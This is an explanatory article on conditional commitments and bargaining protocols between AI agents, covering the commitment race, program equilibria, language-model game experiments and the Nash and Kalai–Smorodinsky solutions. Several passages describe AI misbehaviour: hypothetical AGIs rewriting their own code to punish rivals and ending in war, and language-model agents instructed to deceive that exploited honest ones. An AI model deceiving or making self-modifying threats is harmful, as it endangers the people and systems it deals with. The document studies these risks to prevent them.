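# Conditional commitments to bargaining protocols between AI agents, and their limits

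## What problem is the proposal meant to solve?

An agent that makes a conditional commitment to a bargaining protocol binds itself, before it knows whom it will deal with, to settle future bargains by a stated procedure. The terms of each bargain stay open until the parties meet. AI safety researchers have discussed such commitments since the early 2020s as a way for advanced AI systems to avoid conflicts in which each side has committed early to incompatible demands and can no longer back down.

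The AI systems in question might bargain on behalf of companies or governments, or for ends of their own. Examples in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) include the allocation of computing power among stakeholders, legal settlements, and the contents of the specification for a successor AI that several parties train jointly. (The Center is a research group that works on preventing suffering on a very large scale, and much of the thinking on this subject comes from people who have worked there.)

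### Bargaining problems and the game of Chicken

In Alvin Roth's *Axiomatic Models of Bargaining* (1979), a work of mathematical economics, the parties bargain over a set of feasible alternatives. If they all agree on one, it becomes the outcome. Otherwise they get an outcome specified in advance, so each party has a veto. The disagreement point is what each party gets in that fallback outcome.

Suppose two AI agents working for different companies have to divide 100 hours on a shared computing cluster, and neither gets any time if they fail to agree. That outcome, zero hours each, is the disagreement point. A split of 40 and 40 wastes 20 hours that could have gone to one agent without taking any from the other. It is therefore not Pareto-efficient, since an outcome is Pareto-efficient only if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Every split that uses all 100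 hours is Pareto-efficient, including 90–10 and 50–50, so efficiency alone doesn't determine how much each agent gets. A bargaining problem is a situation like this one, with several efficient outcomes that the parties rank differently and a worse outcome if they cannot settle on one.

Game theorists often illustrate the difficulty with the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The table uses made-up numbers. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff, and the second is the second driver's.

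| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| First driver goes straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Every outcome except the crash is Pareto-efficient. To predict what the drivers might do, we can look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Chicken has two obvious equilibria, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. The driver who swerves gets 1 and would get 0 by going straight, while the other gets 3 and would get 2 by swerving. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could get 3 instead of 2 by going straight.

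In a third equilibrium, each driver privately tosses a coin. This treats the two alike, but they crash one time in four and each gets an average payoff of only 1.5.

The equilibrium selection problem is that a game can have several equilibria without determining which one the players should play. Two drivers can each play their part in a good equilibrium and still crash because they had different equilibria in mind. The problem is worse for the cluster. If both agents name their demands at the same time, any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 hours is a Nash equilibrium, and an agent that expects a 60–40 split in its own favour can easily meet another that expects the same.

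### The commitment race

A well-known trick in Chicken is to visibly throw the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver then gets 1 by swerving or 0 by crashing, and so swerves. The first driver has secured the best payoff in the table by giving up the option to swerve.

The trick fails if the other driver has thrown out their wheel too. Suppose that before setting off, each driver decides whether to remove the wheel without seeing the other's choice. A driver who does it alone gets 3. If both do it, they crash, and if neither does, they play the ordinary game. The decision to commit therefore has the same structure as Chicken, but the players make it earlier and with less information.

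*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) generalised this into a worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level or greater abilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, published the post in August 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety discussion. The argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and give no weight to history. For example, if such an agent faces an unpleasant choice only because somebody arranged it that way, that fact does not affect its decision. Kokotajlo calls these agents consequentialists, using the word more narrowly than philosophers do.

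Kokotajlo describes such agents as bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they adapt to the incentives others set and usually yield to a credible threat. In everyday life, concern for reputation restrains both tendencies. A child may refuse to hand over lunch money, for example, because giving in would invite more bullying. But this restraint disappears when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little enough. An agent that commits first can then largely dictate what a later one does.

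"First" here refers to the order in which each agent learns things and makes choices, not to clock time, as *The Commitment Races problem* explains. An agent that learns of the other's commitment before making its own is at a disadvantage, because its best reply is then to accommodate. Thinking carefully about the other party can therefore itself harm an agent, because the agent may discover a commitment that it will then feel bound to respect.

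The agents would do better as a group if they learned more about the world and each other before committing to anything, but each gains by committing sooner, so they race to commit. Each still has a reason to wait, since a foolish commitment also hurts the agent that makes it, but the pressure to be early leads them to commit when they know less than they should.

Kokotajlo gives an example of how this could end. Two AGIs think briefly about game theory, and each modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. Both policies are meant to be defensive. But one AGI defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as the threshold. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome from any bargaining problem. These are two of the best known, and they do not always pick the same outcome.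 The Nash bargaining solution is also a different concept from the Nash equilibrium. Many years later the two AGIs meet, discover the mismatch, and are stuck in all-out war.

Kokotajlo argues that even a capable agent could be bound by a commitment whose bad outcome a human reader can foresee. The race rewards committing early, so the agent may have made the commitment before it was very capable, or at least before it was wise in the relevant way. Costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo points out that an AGI could make a devastating commitment by altering its own code, which humans cannot do. Some AGIs may also be hard to retaliate against, and reputation may restrain them less. People, too, fight ruinously where there is no authority over them.

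These are arguments from plausibility, and Kokotajlo presents them as such. He opens the post by describing its claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and ends it unsure whether the problem is a big one. However, a note added in September 2020 describes the problem as one of the most important things to be thinking about.

In March 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk listed five factors that could bring intelligent agents into conflict even when conflict leaves all of them worse off. One was incompatible commitments, which the Center compared to the cell in Chicken where both players dare. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) similarly defines costly conflict as a result to which every agent involved would have preferred some other outcome. It also describes how an AI could prove its commitments, as a driver in Chicken does by waving a steering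 wheel. The AI could make copies of itself and let the other party inspect them until satisfied about which commitments are in place. Clifton and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism, because agents that can prove their commitments can also make treaties that hold, but it would also make the steering-wheel trick easier.

### Committing to a procedure

Jesse Clifton, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, made the proposal in the comments under Kokotajlo's post some time after April 2020. It appears in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*.

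Clifton starts from the idea that the commitment race combines two problems that can be partly separated. The first is equilibrium selection, since even agents who know everything relevant may favour different efficient outcomes. The second is that agents commit before they have thought enough. If "thinking more" just means that an agent improves its world-model (its description of the facts that bear on the bargain, such as the options, the payoffs and the other party's aims) and the probabilities it attaches to that model, then it can commit before it finishes thinking, by committing now to act on whatever it believes later. When it meets a future bargaining partner, the two will use some protocol to agree on a world-model, "based on our models at that time", and apply a bargaining solution such as Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's to it.

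In the cluster example, suppose the first agent reasons early on that an even split is fair and commits to demanding 50 of the 100 hours. It then turns out that the second agent can rent 20 hours elsewhere if talks fail, so the disagreement point is 0 hours for the first agent and 20 for the second. An agreement makes 80 more hours available than that, and if the agents value each hour equally, both solutions that Clifton names divide the 80 evenly. The first agent should therefore get 40 hours and the second 60. If the first agent is committed to demanding 50 and the second asks for 60, their demands exceed the hours available. If the first agent had committed to the procedure instead, it would account for the second agent's fallback and settle for 40.

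The procedure is a conditional commitment, a binding policy whose action depends on what the other party does, reports or has committed to. An agent can adopt it as early as it could adopt any fixed demand, so it doesn't have to stay uncommitted while it thinks. The agent's demand still depends on what it knows when it meets the other party.

Clifton did not present this as a complete answer. An agent must still decide which bargaining solutions it will accept, and that choice is itself an equilibrium selection problem. In the example, an agent whose rule was "equal hours, whatever the fallbacks" would still demand 50 even if it knew all the facts. The protocol for agreeing on a world-model raises a similar worry, because other agents may have committed to protocols that this agent never considered, including some it would accept if it saw them. Clifton hoped that the test for acceptable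 protocols could be made flexible enough to include these.

Kokotajlo, replying to Clifton, took the suggestion to be that part of the problem is solvable, because this one commitment might be obviously good to make, even though the race over which others to make, and when, would continue. The commitment seemed reasonable to Kokotajlo as far as it went, but Kokotajlo had questions about the details. It would have to be general enough for the agent making it to get along with agents whose protocols differ somewhat. Some agents might also not want to agree on a world-model at all, even if they were reasonable and cooperative in every other way.

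Kokotajlo also had doubts about the whole exercise. Several earlier commitments had looked good but turned out to be dangerous, so Kokotajlo wanted a stronger reason to believe that this one was safe. When agents are racing to commit prematurely, looking sensible at first sight is a poor reason to trust a commitment.

Clifton conceded that it was not clear how to keep the commitment open to agents with good reasons for refusing, though a trusted "deliberation module" that weighs a counterpart's arguments might help. Clifton also accepted that the general worry was warranted, and said one would at least want to formalise such commitments and ask whether they provide any guarantees, setting aside the equilibrium selection problem, which they do not solve. Kokotajlo agreed, and the thread ended there.

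### What the proposal needs

*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021), a working paper from March 2021, develops the idea further. It describes a family of techniques by which two agents agree on a common model of their situation and use it to reach an agreement. The paper breaks an agent's policy into parts that a designer would have to supply: a way for the agent to report its own model, a set of acceptable methods for combining two models, a rule for accepting or rejecting what the other agent reports, and a set of acceptable bargaining solutions. Together, this breakdown and the forum exchange yield four conditions that must hold for the proposal to work.

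1. The agent can bind itself now to act on beliefs it will form later. This includes unwelcome beliefs. The first agent in the cluster example has to take 40 hours when the facts come out that way, although a flat demand for 50 might have looked better to it on the day it committed.

2. The parties can agree on a world-model. Clifton starts from the observation that agents with different private models may fail to reach a bargain that would benefit both, and adds that each has an incentive to misreport. If the second agent could persuade the first that its fallback was 40 hours rather than 20, the same rule would award it 70 hours instead of 60.

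3. Their sets of acceptable bargaining solutions overlap. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, there is no guarantee that agents can reach mutually beneficial agreements unless there is coordination on how they model the situation and on how they choose among the efficient outcomes. A shared model meets only the first half of that.

4. The counterpart has reason to take part. It may expect to do better with a fixed demand of its own, or it may be one of Kokotajlo's otherwise reasonable agents that will not discuss world-models. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises a darker possibility, that an AI whose goals have come out differently from what its developers intended may lack the motivation to use such methods in the first place.

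## What can conditional commitments achieve, and what do they leave open?

Clifton's proposal is one kind of conditional commitment, and game theorists have worked out in some detail what such commitments can do. These commitments can help players avoid outcomes that are bad for everyone, but they do much less to settle who gets what, and in one respect they make that harder.

### Cooperating with a copy

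The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players can either take 1 for themselves (defect) or give 3 to the other player (cooperate). They choose once, at the same time.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and each player gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. The problem in Chicken is instead that there are too many equilibria.

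In a program game, each player submits a computer program, which then chooses the action. Before choosing, each program receives the source code of the other. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the first solution to the economist R. Preston McAfee, who in 1984 described a program that does the following:

> If the other program's code is the same as this program's code, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

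If both players submit this program, each copy finds that the two texts match and cooperates, so each player gets 3. If the second player switches to a program with a different text, the first player's program defects, and the second player gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. The same is true for the first player, so neither gains by switching. Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist who published the same program in 2004, called such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

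McAfee's program responds to the other program's text, not to its action. This matters because promises about actions can be circular. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both promises, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. If two players instead promise to match each other's action, more than one outcome fits, because they could both cooperate or both defect. Neither problem arises if each program gives a definite action for every text it might receive.

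McAfee's program is fragile because it recognises only exact copies of itself. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld points out that one extra space in the code would break the arrangement. So would rewriting the rule as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", although the meaning is the same. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but developers who write long programs independently, perhaps at different times, are very unlikely to produce the same one. The agents in Clifton's proposal also don't know in advance whom they will meet.

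In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that responds to behaviour instead. With some small probability, it cooperates without checking what the other player would do. Otherwise it runs the other player's program to see how that program would act against it, and does the same. When two of these programs meet, the first runs the second, which may run the first again, and so on until one cooperates without checking. Every other program in the chain then cooperates too. If the probability of cooperating without checking is 10%, the chain is ten programs long on average.

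A player does worse by exploiting this program than by cooperating with it. If the program cooperates with a constant defector 10% of the time, the defector gets 4 one time in ten and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1.3, while a player who cooperates gets 3. The program's choice also doesn't depend on the spacing or wording of the other program's code. Oesterheld's 2022 note proves that it can cooperate with several programs that work quite differently, cooperating if they find a mathematical proof that the other program will. So players can cooperate without agreeing on the same design.

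With three players, a program that simulated both of the others might never finish, because each simulation would start nearly two more on average. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this problem with programs that control the random numbers their simulated opponents receive, so that every chain of simulations ends.

### Almost anything can be an equilibrium

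Kalai and colleagues proved a folk theorem for commitments of this sort, meaning a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. They take any two-player game with finitely many actions and add a set of commitment devices. A device is anything that picks a player's action based on the device the other player has chosen, such as a program, a contract or a lawyer with instructions. Using one is voluntary, so each player can still play the original game.

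The theorem concerns individually rational outcomes, which give each player at least their minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the other player could hold them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1, because a player can always defect. Kalai and colleagues prove that every such game has a single set of devices with which every individually rational outcome or lottery over outcomes results from some Nash equilibrium.

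In their proof, each player submits a target (the outcome or lottery they are aiming for), a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both players name the same target, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum as the random draw that decides the lottery. If the targets differ, each player's fallback action takes effect. In equilibrium, the players name the same target, pick their numbers at random, and choose fallbacks that hold each other to the minimax payoff, which may involve choosing at random between actions.

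Neither player can gain by deviating from this. If the first player always submits 0.7, the second player's number is still equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the remainder is too, and the first player does not influence the lottery. A player who names a different target triggers the other player's fallback action and gets at most the minimax payoff, and the original target was worth at least that much.

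Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem for programs, but it covers only outcomes that players can reach by acting independently, without a shared lottery. In one game that Kalai and colleagues discuss, the best equal payoff under Tennenholtz's theorem is 3.125 for each player, while a shared lottery gives each player 5.

This is good news for the Prisoner's Dilemma but only partly good news for a bargaining problem. In Chicken, the minimax payoff is 1 because a driver can always swerve. With the right pair of commitments, both drivers can swerve and get 2 each, which was not an equilibrium of the original game. But other pairs of commitments support payoffs of 1 and 3, 3 and 1, or any lottery in between, such as one worth 2.4 to the first driver and 1.6 to the second, so the game now has infinitely many equilibria instead of three. Some of them are wasteful. For example, there is an equilibrium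 in which the drivers both swerve half the time and crash half the time, because each still gets 1 on average.

The equilibrium selection problem has therefore grown. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require "a high degree of coordination" because there are so many. They compare the situation to a real estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the two would probably do so if they could talk first. That is plausible, but the bargaining would then happen in that talk, and the commitment devices would only enforce its result.

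A designer could offer the players a narrower set of devices. In a preliminary paper, *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) reports a proof that some commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, and contrasts this with the folk theorem. At best, this would eliminate the inefficient equilibria. Somebody would still have to design the protocol and get both agents to use it. Efficiency also wouldn't determine how the agents divide the payoffs, since in Chicken every division from 1 and 3 to 3 and 1 is efficient.

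Players with conditional commitments may also fail to reach any equilibrium. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first person gets a payoff of 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second person gets the reverse. A third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

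Suppose each person expects the other to submit a flexible program, which asks for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to any program that insists on the opposite one unconditionally. The best reply to such a program is to insist. If both people reason like this, they both submit programs that insist, and the meeting never takes place. Each program was the best choice given what its owner expected, but the expectations were wrong. This is the commitment race in miniature. (As a partial remedy, DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that renegotiate when their first choices clash.)

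### When the option to commit is enough

In some games, the ability to commit does narrow the outcomes. Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, study a simpler kind of commitment, in which players rule out some of their own actions over several rounds before the game begins. In each round, both players simultaneously choose to rule out actions at a small cost, to wait, or to give up the right to make further commitments, which is free. Once nobody rules anything out, they play the game with the actions they have left.

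One game Dutta and Ishii consider is the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which they can only catch together, and hunting hares. In their version, each gets 100 if both hunt the stag and 80 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 20 and the hare hunter 90. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria of the ordinary game, so the hunters could settle for hares because each expects the other to.

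If the hunters can commit, the only outcome left is that they hunt the stag together. If they were about to settle for hares, either of them could give up a little of their payoff to rule out hunting hares. The other would then do best to hunt the stag too, and the hunter who committed would get almost 100 instead of 80. The hunters can't get stuck by both committing to hares either, since each could avoid the small loss by leaving the other to commit alone. Neither ends up needing to rule anything out, because a hunter who could have forced the stag hunt and chose not to must have expected it anyway.

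Dutta and Ishii prove the same for pure coordination games, in which the players rank all outcomes in the same order. But bad equilibria can return if there is only one round, if players cannot give up the right to commit, or if they choose their commitments at random.

More importantly, the argument works only if a player who commits for selfish reasons also brings about the outcome the other player wants. Dutta and Ishii describe aligned preferences as key to their proof for pure coordination games. In Chicken, as with the steering wheel, a driver who commits to going straight gains at the other's expense. Dutta and Ishii's rules allow an equilibrium in which only the first driver commits, since holding back would risk a payoff of 1. They equally allow the mirror image, in which only the second driver commits.

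The option to commit can leave both players worse off. Dutta and Ishii construct a game with three actions per player and only one ordinary equilibrium, which is efficient and gives each player 8. When the players can rule out actions beforehand, they may each get only 6, minus the cost of committing.

### What makes a commitment credible

These results depend on each player being able to tell what the other has committed to. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the theory to players who can also make the disclosure of private information conditional. DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that computer systems could be much better than people at showing others how they work. They add that systems at the time could not achieve the extreme transparency their theorems assume.

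The most direct way is to publish the code. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld imagines a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities, and publishes the system's source code. The other charities' systems could then take that code into account. If the charity kept the code secret, nobody could base their decisions on it.

Another route is smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically and whose terms can depend on other contracts. Nobody needs to understand the agent that signed a smart contract, but the contract covers only what the blockchain controls. DiGiovanni and colleagues also mention a version that needs no AI, in which countries negotiating over the climate pass bills that bind them to a policy only if other countries' bills contain certain terms.

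Written instructions can also serve as commitments. Cooper and colleagues note that when people prompt language models, the prompts can be the programs of a program game and the models can be their interpreters. An outsider can easily read a prompt, but must also know which model will interpret it and how.

If the commitment lies in the model itself, reading it becomes much harder. A large neural network is a mass of numbers, and Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output. Better methods for understanding what goes on inside a network, known as interpretability, would help. Simulation partly avoids the problem, because one can run a network without understanding it. But this works only if the other side hands over a working copy of the system it really uses.

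Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, favour a compromise in which the language model writes a short program that acts for it. Others can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify the program, which they cannot do with the model's weights. However, the program binds the model's owner only if the owner cannot replace it at the last moment.

A commitment to a bargaining protocol would be harder to display than McAfee's program, which fits on one line. The other party would want to check both the rule for dividing the gains and how the agent forms its world-model.

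### Experiments with language models

Until recently, programs were bad at analysing other programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which the entrants' programs received each other's source code. Attempts to analyse the code went so badly that the top three entries ignored it and played at random.

Language models do far better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave a range of them 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers checked the answers by running the programs. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It was still right 84.2% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising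 familiar labels. Models were less accurate on programs that involve chance.

o4-mini, now an old model, misjudged about one program in eight. Such errors matter in a game like Chicken, where an agent that mistakes a firm commitment for a flexible one may cause a crash.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pair rewrote their programs over ten rounds, with each agent seeing its opponent's previous program, and the researchers repeated the process ten times. The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins and one can gain a point by taking a coin that makes the other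 lose two.

The deceptive agents moderately exploited the honest ones, but did not do much better than their opponents overall. In the first round, most programs inspected the other program's code while running, but this became less common later. The agents still reacted to each other when they rewrote their programs between rounds. Only 9.9% of the later programs showed no response to what the opponent had submitted before.

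The researchers then used the payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types of agent spread. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an honest population and a deceptive one were both stable, so mutual transparency did not guarantee the better result.

Agents can also commit through a third party. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games where each player is tempted to free-ride, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without remedies, the models defected throughout. The study then tested four remedies: repeated play with the same partner, reputations, contracts with payments that depend on what each player does, and a mediator. The mediator acts for every player who delegates to it, following a public plan that depends on who else has delegated. Contracts and mediation, the two remedies closest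 to conditional commitments, produced the most cooperation among capable models. Cooperation also rose under simulated selection for high individual payoffs, which suggests that it did not depend on the models being altruistic.

In Glass's experiment, each strategy is a short document in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum equally with the other or takes all of it, and a language model reads both documents to decide what the dictator's strategy requires. Glass had Claude Opus 4.6 judge all 81 pairings of nine strategies (including each strategy against itself). Two other models then judged the same pairings. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 78. Commitments in ordinary language can therefore be clear enough for different readers to interpret them in almost the same way, which an exact comparison of texts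 could never achieve.

The best-scoring strategy shares with exactly those strategies that would share with it, and the worst-scoring one always takes. When the best strategy meets itself, its rule allows either both copies to share or both to take, just as two players who promise to match each other's actions could do either. The judge picked sharing. Glass attributes this to the judge rather than the strategy, so a different judge could in principle have picked taking.

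These experiments provide little evidence about bargaining, because in all of them it was fairly clear what cooperation would look like. In Glass's game, for example, the only way to share was equally, so the strategies could not differ on the size of a fair share. They differed in whom they punished. One strategy takes from anyone who is generous to exploiters, on the grounds that such generosity helps exploiters survive. Another takes from anyone who would take from an unconditionally generous player. Each therefore takes from the other when they meet.

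Glass simulated populations under strong selection, starting from 2,000 random mixtures of the nine strategies. About 80% ended up in a state where the first of these rules flourished and the unconditionally generous died out. The other 20% ended up in one where the second rule protected the unconditionally generous. Both states are stable and cooperative, but followers of different rules who met would be much like Kokotajlo's two AGIs, which went to war because they defined bullying differently.

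## Does agreeing to use a bargaining solution settle the division?

Unlike Glass's sharing game, most bargaining problems have no obvious fair division, because the parties differ in what they can use or in what they can fall back on. Suppose two AI agents, A and B, have to divide 100 units of computing power. A could use all of them, but B can use at most 40. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Each agent's payoff is the number of units it uses, and both know about B's cap. (B might have reason to misstate the cap, but suppose for now that it can't.)

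An even split would waste 10 units, because B could use only 40 of its 50. Efficient divisions use all 100 units and range from 60 for A and 40 for B to 100 for A and none for B. The agents' choice of bargaining solution determines which of these divisions they reach.

### Four solutions to one problem

Let a and b be A's and B's payoffs from an agreement, and let a₀ and b₀ be their payoffs at the disagreement point, which are both zero here.

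The theory of bargaining solutions began in 1950 with John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem*, which derives a solution from a few general assumptions about how the two parties behave. The Nash solution is the outcome that maximises (a − a₀)(b − b₀), the product of the two gains. If B could use any number of units, a 50/50 division would give the largest product, 2,500. Since B can use only 40, the solution is 60/40, with a product of 2,400. Moving another unit from B to A would lower the product to 61 × 39, or 2,379.

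Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed an alternative based on each party's ideal payoff, the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than with no agreement. A's ideal payoff is 100 and B's is 40. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves both parties the same fraction of the way from the disagreement point to their ideals, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Here the fraction f satisfies 100f + 40f = 100, so it is about 0.714. A gets 71.4 units and B gets 28.6.

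Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, defines the egalitarian solution as the one that gives both parties the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. Since B can't use more than 40 units, each agent gets 40 and the other 20 go to waste. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, define it as the Pareto-efficient outcome that is best for whoever gets less. Their version gives A the spare units, so the division is 60/40.

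The utilitarian solution maximises the total, a + b. In this example the total is 100 at every efficient outcome, so the rule does not determine the division. B would get its full 40 if each unit were worth slightly more to B than to A, and nothing if each were worth slightly more to A.

| Solution | Rule | A's units | B's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximise (a − a₀)(b − b₀) | 60 | 40 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equalise the two gains as fractions of the largest possible gains, then make them as large as possible | 71.4 | 28.6 |
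| Egalitarian | Set a − a₀ = b − b₀ and make both as large as possible | 40 | 40 |
| Utilitarian | Maximise a + b | 60 to 100 | 40 to 0 |

### The axioms behind the solutions

Economists usually compare bargaining solutions by their axioms, which are properties that a bargaining rule may or may not have (Kibris 2008). Two axioms cause little dispute. The first is that the outcome should be efficient, at least in the weak sense that the parties could not both do better. The second is that the parties should get equal payoffs if the problem looks the same from both sides. The solutions differ on three other axioms.

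**Scale invariance** means that the outcome doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's payoff. Suppose B earns $3 from each unit of computing power, and we measure B's payoff in dollars but A's still in units of computing power. The Nash product triples for every division, so 60/40 still has the highest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't change either, because it compares each party's payoff as a fraction of its maximum. But the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions change, even though the agents' preferences haven't. The egalitarian solution now gives A 75 units and B 25, since 25 units are worth $75 to B. The utilitarian solution gives B all 40 units it can use.

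An agent's payoffs normally represent only its preferences among outcomes and gambles. Multiplying them all by three leaves those preferences the same, but it can change the division that an egalitarian or utilitarian rule selects. To use either rule, two agents therefore have to agree on an exchange rate between their payoffs. That is fairly easy if both only want computing power, and much harder if one wants computing power and the other wants to protect a forest.

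**Independence of irrelevant alternatives** requires a solution to keep picking the same outcome when other options disappear. If B could use all 100 units, the problem would be symmetric, and both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would divide the units 50/50. If B can use only 60, the Nash solution stays at 50/50, which is still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution shifts to 62.5/37.5 because B's ideal payoff has fallen from 100 to 60, so B loses 12.5 units even though it would not have received more than 50.

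Critics reply that the full range of options should matter. B's ability to use more computing power might be a reason to give B more of it, even if B would never get everything it could use.

**Monotonicity**, in the form that Kalai and Smorodinsky use, applies when new options let one party get at least as much as before for every payoff the other might receive, without changing the other party's ideal payoff. The first party should then end up with no less than before.

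The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose B's last 10 units have to run on inefficient machines, so that each unit B gets beyond its 30th takes seven away from A. The Nash solution gives A 70 units and B 30. Engineers then fix the machines, so that each of B's last 10 units takes only one from A, as in the original example. For any amount that B gets, A can now have at least as much as before, and often much more. Yet the Nash solution moves to 60/40, so A loses 10 units because of the improvement. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A gets 71.4 units before and after the repair.

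Rachmilevitch explains that the Nash solution is the only one that satisfies weak efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. If monotonicity replaces independence, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only one that qualifies, so no solution can satisfy all five axioms.

| Solution | Scale invariance | Independence | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes | No |
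| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Yes |
| Egalitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Utilitarian | No | Yes, if it breaks ties consistently | No |

An agent willing to compare payoffs between parties can have both independence and monotonicity by using the egalitarian solution. It also gets a stronger kind of monotonicity, under which nobody loses from any new option. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lacks this property: if B's cap rises from 40 to 60, A's share falls from 71.4 to 62.5. Under the egalitarian solution, both shares rise from 40 to 50. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, prove that, given some other weak axioms, egalitarian solutions are the only monotonic ones in a much larger class of games.

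So the axioms clarify what is at stake in choosing a bargaining solution, but they don't determine which one to choose. Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* derives the Nash solution without independence of irrelevant alternatives, using scale invariance and a widely accepted principle of distributive justice. Someone who rejects independence might still accept that argument, but someone who cares most about monotonicity would still have a reason to reject the Nash solution.

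According to Kibris, a bargaining rule can serve as a prediction of how real negotiations end or as the kind of advice an arbitrator gives. An agent that commits to a solution uses the rule as a demand, which is more dangerous because the other party may have a different demand.

### When each agent has a different solution in mind

Suppose A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, and they agree on every fact. A demands 71.4 units and B demands 40, but there are only 100 to divide, so bargaining fails and both get nothing.

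If A had committed to Nash and B to Kalai–Smorodinsky, A would have asked for 60 units and B for 28.6. Those demands are compatible but leave 11.4 units unclaimed. The agents would be less likely to choose these solutions if they could foresee the problem. Nalebuff (2019) observes that when two ways of looking at a negotiation lead to different results, each side picks the one that favours it.

Nalebuff once negotiated with a partner 2,000 times larger that could buy ingredients much more cheaply. A deal would save $5 million, and the two sides had to agree on how to split it. Besides the problem of competing axioms, Nalebuff worries that the same axioms can lead to different results when people frame the problem differently. Two agents that had both committed to the Nash solution could therefore still disagree about the division.

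Choosing a bargaining solution raises the equilibrium selection problem again, as Clifton conceded. The agents rank the solutions differently for the same reason they rank the divisions differently.

The agents have still reduced the amount in dispute from 40 units to 11.4 by limiting themselves to these two solutions. Before, A could have asked for anything from 60 to 100 units without waste. Rachmilevitch proposes the condition that each party should get at least the smaller of what the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would give it. In the example, that guarantees A 60 units and B 28.6.

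But agreeing on this condition doesn't settle how to divide the remaining 11.4 units. Rachmilevitch proves that adding independence of irrelevant alternatives to the condition yields the Nash solution, while adding monotonicity yields the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

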